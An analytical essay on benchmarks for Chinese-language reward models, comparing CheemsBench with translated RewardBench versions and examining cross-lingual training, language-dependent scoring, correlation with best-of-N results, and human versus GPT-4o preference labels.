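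Translation also adds no material that the English benchmark lacked, so a translated RewardBench has none of the couplets, idioms, classical poems and university entrance examination questions in CheemsBench. The phrasing is worse too. A machine might translate "make a decision about the date" as 对日期做出一个决定, which is understandable but stiff, where a Chinese writer would probably just write 定日期. If both answers in a pair are equally stiff, the pair cannot be used to test whether a model recognises natural Chinese.

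Some labels depend on local knowledge. Suppose an English prompt asks how much to tip a waiter, and the answer labelled as preferred recommends 20%. The translated answer keeps that label, although diners in mainland China do not normally tip.

Cultural norms cause a similar problem. Gureja and colleagues found cases where a native speaker's preference was the opposite of the original English one. In one Indonesian example about taking valerian root and kava for anxiety, one answer gives general guidance on preparing the herbs and the other declines. Many Chinese readers use herbal remedies and might find the refusal overcautious. Gureja and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not explicitly test such cultural preferences.

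The results also do not show regional differences within Chinese. The benchmark lists both simplified and traditional characters but reports Chinese in a single column, so it is unclear whether a reward model is worse at judging text for readers in Taiwan or Hong Kong.

### Chinese scores on translated pairs

The 23 models in the full results averaged 68.1% accuracy on the general pairs in Chinese and 67.8% across all the languages, so Chinese was about as hard as the rest. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 83.1% in Chinese. Generative models scored about 3 points lower on average across the 23 languages than on the English RewardBench, and discriminative models scored more than 8 points lower.

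On the harder translation pairs, however, the ten best models averaged 80.5% when the answers were in Chinese and 68.9% when they were in English. Each individual model's score comes from only 100 pairs, and the Chinese translations may have contained more obvious mistakes. Still, these models had no general difficulty reading Chinese.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, made their own translations of RewardBench into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. All four existing models they tested did worst in Chinese. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on both translated tests and CheemsBench. The English and CheemsBench figures come from Wen and colleagues, with those for GPT-4o taken from their appendix.

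| Model | RewardBench, English | Chinese, Gureja and colleagues | Chinese, Hong and colleagues | CheemsBench, Open Prompt | CheemsBench, Human Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 79.0 | – | 72.2 | 69.6 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | – | 69.6 | 71.5 | 67.7 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | – | 73.1 | 73.4 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 84.0 | 76.1 | – | 68.5 | 61.0 |
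| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 83.2 | 72.0 | – | 70.8 | 64.7 |

GPT-4o's scores on the two translated tests differ by almost eight points. The two teams translated and filtered the items separately, and they may have used different versions of GPT-4o. Hong and colleagues also averaged the four sections with equal weight, while Gureja and colleagues weighted them by size, so reasoning counted for about half of their average. Unlike the English original, a translated benchmark is evidently not a standard test.

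### Does 0.94 in English and 0.75 in Chinese mean weak Chinese?

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best existing model on CheemsBench, has an accuracy of 0.938 on RewardBench and 0.754 on CheemsBench's public prompts. Wen and colleagues treat drops of this size as evidence that reward models have considerable room for improvement in Chinese. But the two benchmarks also differ in their prompts, how close the answers are in quality, and where the labels came from.

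Most RewardBench labels have a reason that can be checked, whereas CheemsBench labels record preferences, sometimes between answers of nearly equal quality. Some RewardBench pairs also contain clues unrelated to quality. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that correct mathematics answers give the result in a box, while rejected ones give it after the heading "# Answer". GPT-4 helped to decide the labels for some of the hard chat items, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's judgements. Leaked prompts may also have raised some scores.

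The same paper gives scores for three leading reward models on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, two harder benchmarks that are also in English:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | CheemsBench, Open Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1 | 70.7 | 66.9 | 75.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 70.1 | 62.3 | 72.1 |

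All three models score more than 20 points lower on RM-Bench, which is also in English, and all three do better on CheemsBench's Chinese prompts than on either of the harder English tests. The fall from 0.94 to 0.75 is therefore not enough to show that a model is weak in Chinese. RewardBench may be unusually easy for models of this kind.

The inference is much safer for models that drop to chance. GRM-gemma2-2B-rewardmodel-ft scores 0.884 on RewardBench and 0.471 on CheemsBench's public prompts. Close pairs and noisy labels would lower a competent model's accuracy, but not to chance on a benchmark that also contains many easy pairs. RM-Gemma-2B, by contrast, scores 0.654 on RewardBench and 0.662 on the same Chinese prompts.

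The translated tests are better evidence of a language effect than the gap between benchmarks, because they keep the same prompts, answers and labels. Compared with their scores on English RewardBench, the four models in Gureja and colleagues' results average about 9 points lower on the Chinese version and about 15 points lower on CheemsBench's public prompts. But some of the 9 points may come from translation errors, removed items and different averaging.

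### A comparison that would isolate language

Testing in both directions would separate the effect of Chinese from the effect of translation. A tester would need English items with a Chinese translation and Chinese items with an English translation. Here are some invented accuracies for one reward model:

| Items | Tested in English | Tested in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Written in English | 90% | 78% |
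| Written in Chinese | 79% | 75% |

The English items lose 12 points in Chinese, and this loss includes any weakness in Chinese plus any damage from translation. The Chinese items are only 4 points lower in Chinese than in English. There the translated version is the English one, so translation damage hides part of the weakness. Averaging the two differences cancels the damage:

$$\text{language effect} = \frac{(a_{EE} - a_{EC}) + (a_{CE} - a_{CC})}{2}$$

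Here a is accuracy, its first subscript is the language in which people wrote the items, and its second is the language of the test. In the example, the language effect is 8 points and the translation damage is 4 points, which is half the difference between 12 and 4. The harder Chinese items do not distort the result, because the method compares each item only with its own translation.

The calculation assumes that translation does equal damage in both directions and that the labels remain correct. Bilingual annotators could check the labels by judging each pair in both languages without seeing the original label. The calculation would then include only the pairs they judge the same way in both languages. The other pairs would be worth reporting separately, since they would show where preferences depend on language or culture.

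Gureja et al. and Hong et al. measured only the first difference. To measure the second, someone would have to translate CheemsBench into English. WritingPreferenceBench covers both languages, but it does not measure the second difference because different people judged different pairs in each language.

### Training in one language and testing in another

Hong and colleagues also tested whether a reward model for Chinese should learn from Chinese data. They assembled 86,000 English preference pairs from five datasets and made machine-translated copies in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained a separate discriminative reward model on each copy, starting from two small multilingual models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The table compares the English-trained and Chinese-trained versions on the Chinese translation of RewardBench, with accuracy in per cent:

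| Base model | Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 68.7 | 59.9 | 81.2 | 52.6 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | English | 54.7 | 64.0 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Chinese | 69.8 | 64.7 | 81.8 | 61.3 | 69.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | English | 58.7 | 67.8 | 84.3 | 78.2 | 72.2 |

English training gave both base models a higher average than Chinese training, and it also gave the higher average in the other three languages. Hong and colleagues call English the lingua franca of reward modelling. In Chinese, however, the whole advantage comes from the reasoning section. Without it, the Chinese-trained models lead by 2.8 points with Llama and 1.8 with Qwen. On ordinary chat, they lead by more than 10 points.

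The Llama model trained on Chinese scored close to chance on reasoning. The English-trained version reached 79.3% on the same translated items, so the items were usable and the problem must have arisen in training. The machine translator may have garbled code and formulas in the training pairs, although Hong and colleagues favour another explanation.

They argue that training on other languages damages the base model's internal representations, the lists of numbers with which it encodes a text. To test this, they gave each reward model the same passages in five languages and stacked the five resulting lists into a matrix. They then calculated how much of the matrix a single direction could account for:

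$$f = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \sigma_4 + \sigma_5}$$

The σ values are the matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of each independent direction, with σ₁ the largest. A value of f near 1 means the model encodes all five languages in almost the same way. English-trained models stayed closest to the base model, and Korean-trained ones moved furthest. The models that kept their original representations also tended to be more accurate, but poor translations could explain both effects, so the pattern does not establish the cause.

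Hong and colleagues then used the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Models trained with the English reward model did better than those trained with the local-language one, except in Chinese, where the two tied. The tie is consistent with the table, because the test consisted of general instructions, and Chinese training had helped on chat. An LLM judge picked the winners, so the experiment is weak evidence of what Chinese readers would prefer.

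### Chinese and English data on one base model

Wen and colleagues' experiment allows a larger comparison. They trained reward models based on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on 13 existing training sets, four Chinese and nine English, and tested them on CheemsBench. The last two rows below are parts of their own dataset, CheemsPreference, which they tested in a separate experiment on the same base model.

| Training data | Language | Open Prompt accuracy | Human Instruction accuracy |
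|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | English | 0.768 | 0.748 |
| Skywork | English | 0.757 | 0.749 |
| HH-RLHF | English | 0.753 | 0.740 |
| MathPreference | English | 0.566 | 0.502 |
| Huozi | Chinese | 0.728 | 0.682 |
| Kyara | Chinese | 0.705 | 0.664 |
| HH-RLHF-cn | Chinese | 0.704 | 0.646 |
| Zhihu | Chinese | 0.463 | 0.487 |
| CheemsPreference, GPT-4o labels | Chinese | 0.778 | 0.743 |
| CheemsPreference, human labels | Chinese | 0.852 | 0.823 |

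The best English dataset, UltraFeedback, beat the best existing Chinese one, Huozi, by 4 points on public prompts and 6.6 on users' prompts, even though the test was entirely in Chinese. Wen and colleagues conclude that existing Chinese datasets need improvement. They ran each experiment only once, so differences of about a point mean little, but these gaps are larger.

The base model already reads Chinese well, so it mainly learns from preference data which answers are better, and good English labels can teach it that. The result therefore doesn't show that English is a better language for training. Poor or narrow data doesn't help in either language. Training on the English MathPreference set gave results little better than guessing, and training on the small Chinese Zhihu set gave results slightly worse than guessing.

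The GPT-4o row is the most useful for separating quality from language, because GPT-4o labelled this part of CheemsPreference and GPT-4, a strong model of the same family, labelled UltraFeedback. The Chinese set scores 1 point higher than UltraFeedback on public prompts and half a point lower on users' prompts. The prompts, answers and dataset sizes differ, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the other Chinese sets did badly because of their content rather than their language. The human-labelled row is far ahead, partly because the same team's annotators also labelled the test.

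HH-RLHF-cn appears, from its name, to be a Chinese version of Anthropic's HH-RLHF. If it is a translation, then translating the training data lowered scores by 4.9 points on public prompts and 9.4 on users' prompts. That drop, together with Hong and colleagues' experiment, is a reason to prefer original English data to a machine translation of it.

What reward models learn from Chinese data also carries over to English. The reward model trained only on the human-labelled Chinese data scored 0.897 on English RewardBench, and the one trained on all of CheemsPreference scored 0.919.

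### Multilingual human preferences since 2025

HelpSteer3-Preference, which Wang and colleagues released in March 2025, has 40,476 human-labelled preference pairs. Of these, 8,063 are multilingual, and about 2,400 of the multilingual pairs (30.2%) are Chinese. The team did not separate simplified from traditional Chinese when selecting the prompts.

Three to five people fluent in the language judged each pair independently, on a scale from one answer being much better to the other being much better. Under the guidelines, they had to mark down answers in the wrong language. The team kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded the pair if even those were far apart. Agreement in the multilingual part was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.857, but the team calculated it after removing these judgements and pairs.

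The prompts in the Chinese pairs come from ChatGPT conversations that users shared before April 2023, so they are fairly old and perhaps simpler than what people ask now. The answers come from 17 models by NVIDIA, Google, Mistral, Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake. None of these developers is Chinese, so the pairs probably contain less of the fluent Chinese that a reward model has to judge in a Chinese product.

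A reward model trained only on the multilingual pairs scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, against 79.9% for one trained on the much larger English part. On JudgeBench the English-trained model scored higher, 73.7% to 69.4%. The multilingual model did better on RM-Bench because it was less biased toward longer answers. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, its success rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%, while the English-trained model's fell from 84.6% to 59.8%.

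The language may not be the cause, because a different company supplied the annotators for the multilingual part, and they may have cared less about length. Both benchmarks are in English, so the experiment shows that human judgements in Chinese and other languages can improve a reward model's performance in English, but it does not measure how much 2,400 Chinese pairs help with Chinese.

Translated benchmarks are still in use. *M-Prometheus* (2025), which introduces open multilingual judges, reports M-RewardBench results for individual languages. *Lost in Translation* (2026) translates a benchmark for judging answers about images into 25 languages.

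### Scores that shift with the language

A model can judge translated pairs accurately and still score the same answer differently in different languages. Zhou and colleagues gave eight judges and reward models the same answers in 23 languages and compared the scores. The judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages on a five-point scale. Reward models tended to score an answer higher if its language was rarer on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81), and they gave English the lowest scores. An answer in Chinese would therefore tend to score higher than the same answer in English.

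In one example, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B compared two answers to the question of why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, it correctly preferred the answer that challenged the premise. But it scored the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a single cut-off between those scores would have blocked the English version and let the Ukrainian one through.

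Zhou and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores to text they predict less well. Languages that the models predicted less well did receive higher scores, but scores still differed by language after the researchers controlled for this. Adjusting the scores separately for each language removed about 61% of the difference between languages in how many answers passed a common cut-off. This adjustment relies on software to identify the language, and the software mislabelled 44% of test prompts that mixed English with Hindi. Chinese answers that include English could be mislabelled too.

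CheemsBench cannot detect such a shift because it only compares answers to the same prompt, and nearly all of those answers are in Chinese. The shift matters to a developer who trains one language model on Chinese and English prompts together or filters both with a single score cut-off. Scoring the same answers in both languages would reveal it and would require no new preference labels.

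## Human labels, AI labels and the prediction of practical use

A benchmark is useful to a developer if the reward models that score well on it also work well in practice. Wen and colleagues report that CheemsBench predicts practical performance better than RewardBench, RMB or copies of CheemsBench labelled by GPT-4o. They also trained reward models on human labels and on GPT-4o's labels, and concluded that human supervision is necessary. The evidence supports weaker versions of both claims.

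### Choosing the best of 32 answers

The first claim rests on best-of-N sampling with N = 32. Wen and colleagues had 26 open reward models each choose one of 32 answers to every prompt in three tasks:

| Task | Prompts | Model that wrote the answers | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human win rate | 87 Chinese instructions that are not in CheemsBench | Qwen2-72B-Instruct | People |
| MT-bench-zh | Two-turn Chinese prompts | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o |
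| MT-bench | Two-turn English prompts | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | GPT-4o |

In the first task, people compared each of the 32 answers with one fixed answer from the same model and marked it +1 if it was better and −1 if it was not. That took 2,784 judgements. The team could then test any number of reward models without more human labelling, because people had already marked every answer a reward model might pick.

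The team then used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the ranking of the 26 reward models on each benchmark matched their ranking on each task. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The benchmarks were the two halves of CheemsBench, the same two halves with GPT-4o's labels, RewardBench, and the pairwise and best-of-N parts of RMB.

According to Wen and colleagues, CheemsBench had significantly stronger correlations than the other benchmarks on both the Chinese and the English tasks. They published the correlations only as a bar chart without printed values, so readers cannot tell exactly how large the lead is. They report no confidence intervals or significance tests, and do not say whether they ranked the reward models by accuracy, exact match or the overall score.

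### How much 26 reward models can show

Twenty-six reward models are a small sample for comparing correlations. If CheemsBench's true correlation were around 0.7, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.42 to 0.86, and for a rival benchmark at 0.5 it would run from about 0.13 to 0.75. The comparison is somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, because every benchmark ranked the same models. Even so, a gap between 0.7 and 0.5 would be statistically significant only if the two benchmarks had a correlation of about 0.8 with each other.

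A few very weak reward models can also produce a moderate correlation. If three of the 26 come last on both the benchmark and the task, and the benchmark ranks the other 23 at random, the expected correlation is still 0.31. With five such models it is 0.47. Three of the discriminative models on the CheemsBench leaderboard scored close to chance, but Wen and colleagues do not list the 26 they used here, so it is unclear whether these three were among them. A developer choosing between good reward models needs to know whether the correlation holds among those models.

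The human task has only 87 instructions, so one reward model's win rate has a standard error of about five points, and the order of models with similar win rates is unreliable. This noise would tend to lower every benchmark's correlation, so it does not explain why CheemsBench's was higher than the others'. The task is also easier than finding the best of 32 answers, because a reward model gets full credit for any answer that beats the fixed one.

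Wen and colleagues do not say who judged this task. If the judges came from the same pool as the CheemsBench annotators and followed the same guideline, some of the correlation would reflect their shared standard.

In the other two tasks, GPT-4o was the judge, so the results show which reward models pick answers that GPT-4o rates highly. That should have favoured the copies of CheemsBench with GPT-4o's labels, but the human-labelled originals still did better, which is probably the most persuasive part of the experiment.

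This does not mean that GPT-4o was a poor judge of Chinese. The team prompted it to output only A, B or C, without reasoning, and each verdict covered a single pair. Its labels were also less consistent than the human ones. A benchmark with noisy labels is worse at predicting everything, including later decisions by the same judge.

Papers on other benchmarks report similar results. *RMB*, which covers more than 49 real-world scenarios, claims a positive correlation with alignment performance, which Fudan NLP Lab, its developer, describes as stronger than that of other benchmarks. *Personalized RewardBench* also claims a significantly higher correlation than other benchmarks. These claims can all be true because each team chose its own tasks. Malik and colleagues point out that the correlation depends on this choice, which makes it hard to compare benchmarks this way. An independent test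 of CheemsBench on Chinese tasks chosen by another team would be more useful than a larger version of the original test.

### How accuracy translates into results

Much of the CheemsBench team had already studied the general question. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They treated one of the ten as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, and repeated this with each model in the role of the true one, which gave 90 combinations. They then optimised a language model against each reward model and measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

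$$\text{share achieved} = \frac{J(\pi_{\text{substitute}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

J is the average true quality of a language model's answers. π₀ is the model before optimisation, and the other two are the versions optimised against the substitute and against the true measure. If quality starts at 1.0 and rises to 3.0 with the true measure and 2.4 with the substitute, the share is 1.4/2.0 = 0.7.

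The Spearman correlation between accuracy on RewardBench and this share was 0.753 for best-of-N sampling and 0.610 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. CheemsBench has been checked only against best-of-N sampling, the easier of the two to predict.

The relationship between accuracy and best-of-N sampling is simple in an idealised case. Suppose a reward model's score equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both follow a normal distribution. The 2024 paper solved the resulting equations numerically, but they also lead to a short formula:

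$$\text{share achieved} = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(\text{accuracy} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

A reward model with 75% accuracy achieves 71% of the possible improvement, and one with 86% accuracy achieves 90%. Guessing gives 50% accuracy and no improvement.

The formula also shows why the choice of test answers matters. CheemsBench compares answers from models of very different strength, while the 32 candidates in best-of-N sampling come from one model. If the candidates varied half as much in quality as the benchmark answers and the noise stayed the same, the reward model's accuracy would fall from 75% to about 65%, and it would achieve only 45% of the possible improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) makes the same point about reinforcement learning, where the reward model scores only answers from the language model being trained. Accuracy on other answers may therefore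 be misleading.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested this by rebuilding the test set with answers from the model being optimised. The correlation fell to 0.644 for best-of-N sampling and rose slightly to 0.648 for PPO. A test set of mixed answers can therefore overstate a reward model's accuracy but still rank reward models in roughly the right order, which is what the CheemsBench correlation measures.

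The type of prompt mattered more. Accuracy on mathematics had a correlation of 0.610 with the results of best-of-N sampling on mathematics, compared with 0.288 for accuracy on ordinary chat. A developer building a Chinese mathematics tutor should therefore look at the relevant CheemsBench categories before the overall score.

The formula assumes random errors, but real reward models also make systematic ones, such as overrating long answers. Some of the experiment's results were far from the predicted relationship. When one reward model served as the true measure, true quality hardly fell with further optimisation, but when another did, true quality fell noticeably for almost all the substitutes, including some with similar accuracy.

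### The case for five answers per prompt

The same experiments are part of the reason CheemsBench has five answers per prompt, but they support that design only modestly. Measuring accuracy on five answers instead of two raised the correlation from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N sampling and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. These gains are smaller than the margins on the two-answer figures, which were 0.039 and 0.047.

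More answers also take more work to annotate. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons annotators could make, extra answers helped best-of-N sampling at first, but the benefit soon shrank. They brought no significant advantage for PPO. The researchers compared nine metrics, but did not include exact match, which makes up half of the CheemsBench overall score.

Evidence from human votes supports accuracy as the main metric. LMArena runs a public site where people vote between chatbots. Its paper *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* describes language models fine-tuned with the help of different reward models by direct preference optimisation, which trains on preference pairs. LMArena then scored each fine-tuned model using real human preferences. On the human preference data, accuracy predicted those scores better than any other metric, while two measures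 of rank correlation had almost no predictive value. The same two measures had done as well as accuracy in the 2024 experiments with artificial preferences. The ranking of metrics therefore seems to depend on the set-up, and nobody has repeated the comparison in Chinese.

Even if a benchmark predicts practical use well, no single reward model is best for everybody. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can give much worse results when the reward model and the language model being trained come from different model families. The top-ranked reward model on CheemsBench may therefore be a poor choice for a developer whose language model belongs to another family.

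### How the team filtered GPT-4o's labels

In CheemsPreference, the team's training set, annotators labelled 3,260 prompts and GPT-4o labelled another 27,861. GPT-4o's separate verdicts often formed cycles. The team could have merged the answers in each cycle, as they did for CheemsBench. They chose instead to delete labels, using a method they call distant supervision:

1. Train a reward model on the human-labelled part.
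2. Have it score all the answers that GPT-4o compared.
3. Keep a GPT-4o label only if the reward model also gives the preferred answer a higher score.

Suppose GPT-4o preferred answer 1 to answer 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, and the reward model gives the three answers scores of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.5. The team keeps the first two labels, which agree with the scores, and deletes the third, which ranks the lowest-scoring answer above the highest-scoring one. The remaining labels cannot form a cycle because they all follow the same set of scores.

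The reward model trained on human labels agrees with the benchmark about 84% of the time, and GPT-4o about 70%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on about 59% of pairs and both wrong on about 5%. The filter would keep the labels for this 64% of pairs, where the two agree, and about 92% of those labels would be correct. The two probably share some mistakes, so the real accuracy of the kept labels is likely to be lower.

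The filter deletes labels but does not replace GPT-4o's wrong labels with correct ones. It also removes the pairs that GPT-4o labelled correctly and the reward model got wrong. The remaining labels therefore match the existing preferences of the human-trained reward model, on a wider range of prompts.

The team also balanced the data by length, which needs no human labels. They split the pairs by whether the preferred answer was longer or shorter, then removed pairs at random from the larger group until the two were equal in size. A reward model can then no longer gain by always choosing the longer answer, although this does not control how much longer the preferred answers are.

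Wen and colleagues do not report how many labels the two steps removed. The published total for the GPT-4o part is 332,370 comparisons, or about 12 per prompt. That is nearly every possible pair of answers, so the total is probably the count before filtering.

### What each kind of label contributed

To measure the effect of each step, the team trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on each version of the data. The table gives the overall CheemsBench score and the accuracy on the English RewardBench:

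| Training labels | CheemsBench overall | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 0.647 | 0.897 |
| GPT-4o labels only | 0.549 | 0.822 |
| GPT-4o labels, balanced for length | 0.571 | 0.865 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered | 0.632 | 0.909 |
| GPT-4o labels, filtered and balanced | 0.634 | 0.917 |
| Human labels and filtered, balanced GPT-4o labels | 0.657 | 0.919 |

A reward model trained on human labels for 3,260 prompts scored almost ten points higher than one trained on GPT-4o labels for more than eight times as many prompts. Filtering the GPT-4o labels with the human-trained model closed most of that gap, while length balancing closed about a fifth of it. Balancing after filtering added almost nothing, perhaps because filtering had already removed many of the labels that favoured longer responses.

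The three best scores, from 0.634 to 0.657, are too close to rank firmly, because each comes from a single training run and sampling error on a benchmark of this size is about 0.01. The team trained for two epochs (passes through the data) on the human-labelled part because that gave the best results. They do not say how they judged this, and if they used CheemsBench itself, the 0.647 is slightly too high.

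The filtered set's labels depend on the human labels through the filter, so its score of 0.634 measures a combination of human and AI labels. Describing the set as AI-labelled data that nearly matches human data is therefore misleading. GPT-4o's labels score 0.549 and 0.571 without human help.

### Whether human supervision is necessary

Wen and colleagues conclude from these results that human supervision is necessary. It was needed to reach a score of about 0.65, but GPT-4o's labels alone were enough to train a competent reward model. That model scored 0.549, slightly above the 0.535 of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, the best existing model.

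Part of that gain probably comes from a better fit to one team's standard. The human training labels followed the same protocol as the test labels, and the annotators presumably came from the same pool. A reward model trained on them learns what people in general prefer, but also how this team ranks a terse answer against a thorough one, or how much it penalises a stray English word. Both kinds of learning raise the model's accuracy on CheemsBench.

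The team's experiment with smaller models suggests the same thing. They trained Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on CheemsPreference, and accuracy rose with size. The chart has no printed values, but its scale starts at 0.78, so even the smallest model apparently did better than Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose accuracy was about 0.75. The smallest model had probably learned the labelling standard, since a model that small is unlikely to understand Chinese better. Skywork's model may also have been at a disadvantage because its training data was mostly unrelated.

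On RewardBench, the human-labelled Chinese data beat GPT-4o's labels by 7.5 points. A fit to the CheemsBench guideline cannot easily explain this gap, because different people made RewardBench and most of its labels have a checkable reason. However, length balancing alone recovered 4.3 of those points, so more than half of the human advantage may come from GPT-4o's preference for longer answers, which a developer can correct without hiring annotators.

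Annotators from another organisation could relabel a few hundred CheemsBench prompts under their own guideline at fairly low cost. This would directly test why the reward models trained on human labels and on GPT-4o's labels are 7.4 points apart in accuracy on public prompts. If the gap stayed about the same, it would be due to human supervision. If it shrank to two or three points, most of it came from a standard shared by the human training labels and the benchmark. The team could also have had these reward models choose among the 32 answers in the human win-rate task, but it reports only benchmark scores for them.

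### Newer judges

The experiment compares people with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that had to answer without reasoning, so it doesn't show whether a newer judge's labels would still fall short. Few studies directly compare newer judges with people on Chinese text. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 12 points above GPT-4o on LegalRewardBench, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people on fewer than two-thirds of the Chinese creative writing pairs in WritingPreferenceBench. Newer judges seem much better at comparisons that depend on knowledge, but unreliable on matters of taste.

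A better judge would also make the filter in distant supervision less useful. GPT-4o is right 70% of the time and the human-trained reward model 84%, so if their mistakes are independent, about 69% of the labels that the filter deletes are wrong. With a judge that is right 87% of the time, only 44% would be wrong, and the filter would discard more good labels than bad ones. It makes sense only while the judge is less accurate than the reward model that checks it.

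Human preference data still matters to companies that have a lot of it. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at two Californian universities and the company behind LMArena, used two reward models to score answers from 18 recent language models. The company had trained one on more than five million human preference pairs. The other, the public Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, agreed less often with people. Rankings built from the company model's scores had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with the company's public leaderboards, compared with 0.25 to 0.54 for rankings built from the public model's scores.

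In the results Malik and colleagues published, that public model scored 78.4 on RewardBench 2, the usual measure, above Claude Opus 4 at 76.5. But RewardBench 2 mostly avoids preference labels, so a high score is little evidence that a model agrees with voters.

The *DualEval* comparison has some of the same weaknesses as the CheemsBench one. The company's reward model is four times the size of the public one and was probably trained on votes from the same site that produces the leaderboards. On 500 everyday queries with no correct answers, the rankings from the two reward models had a correlation of only 0.25. Replacing human judges with a reward model on such questions therefore also means choosing whose preferences to measure.
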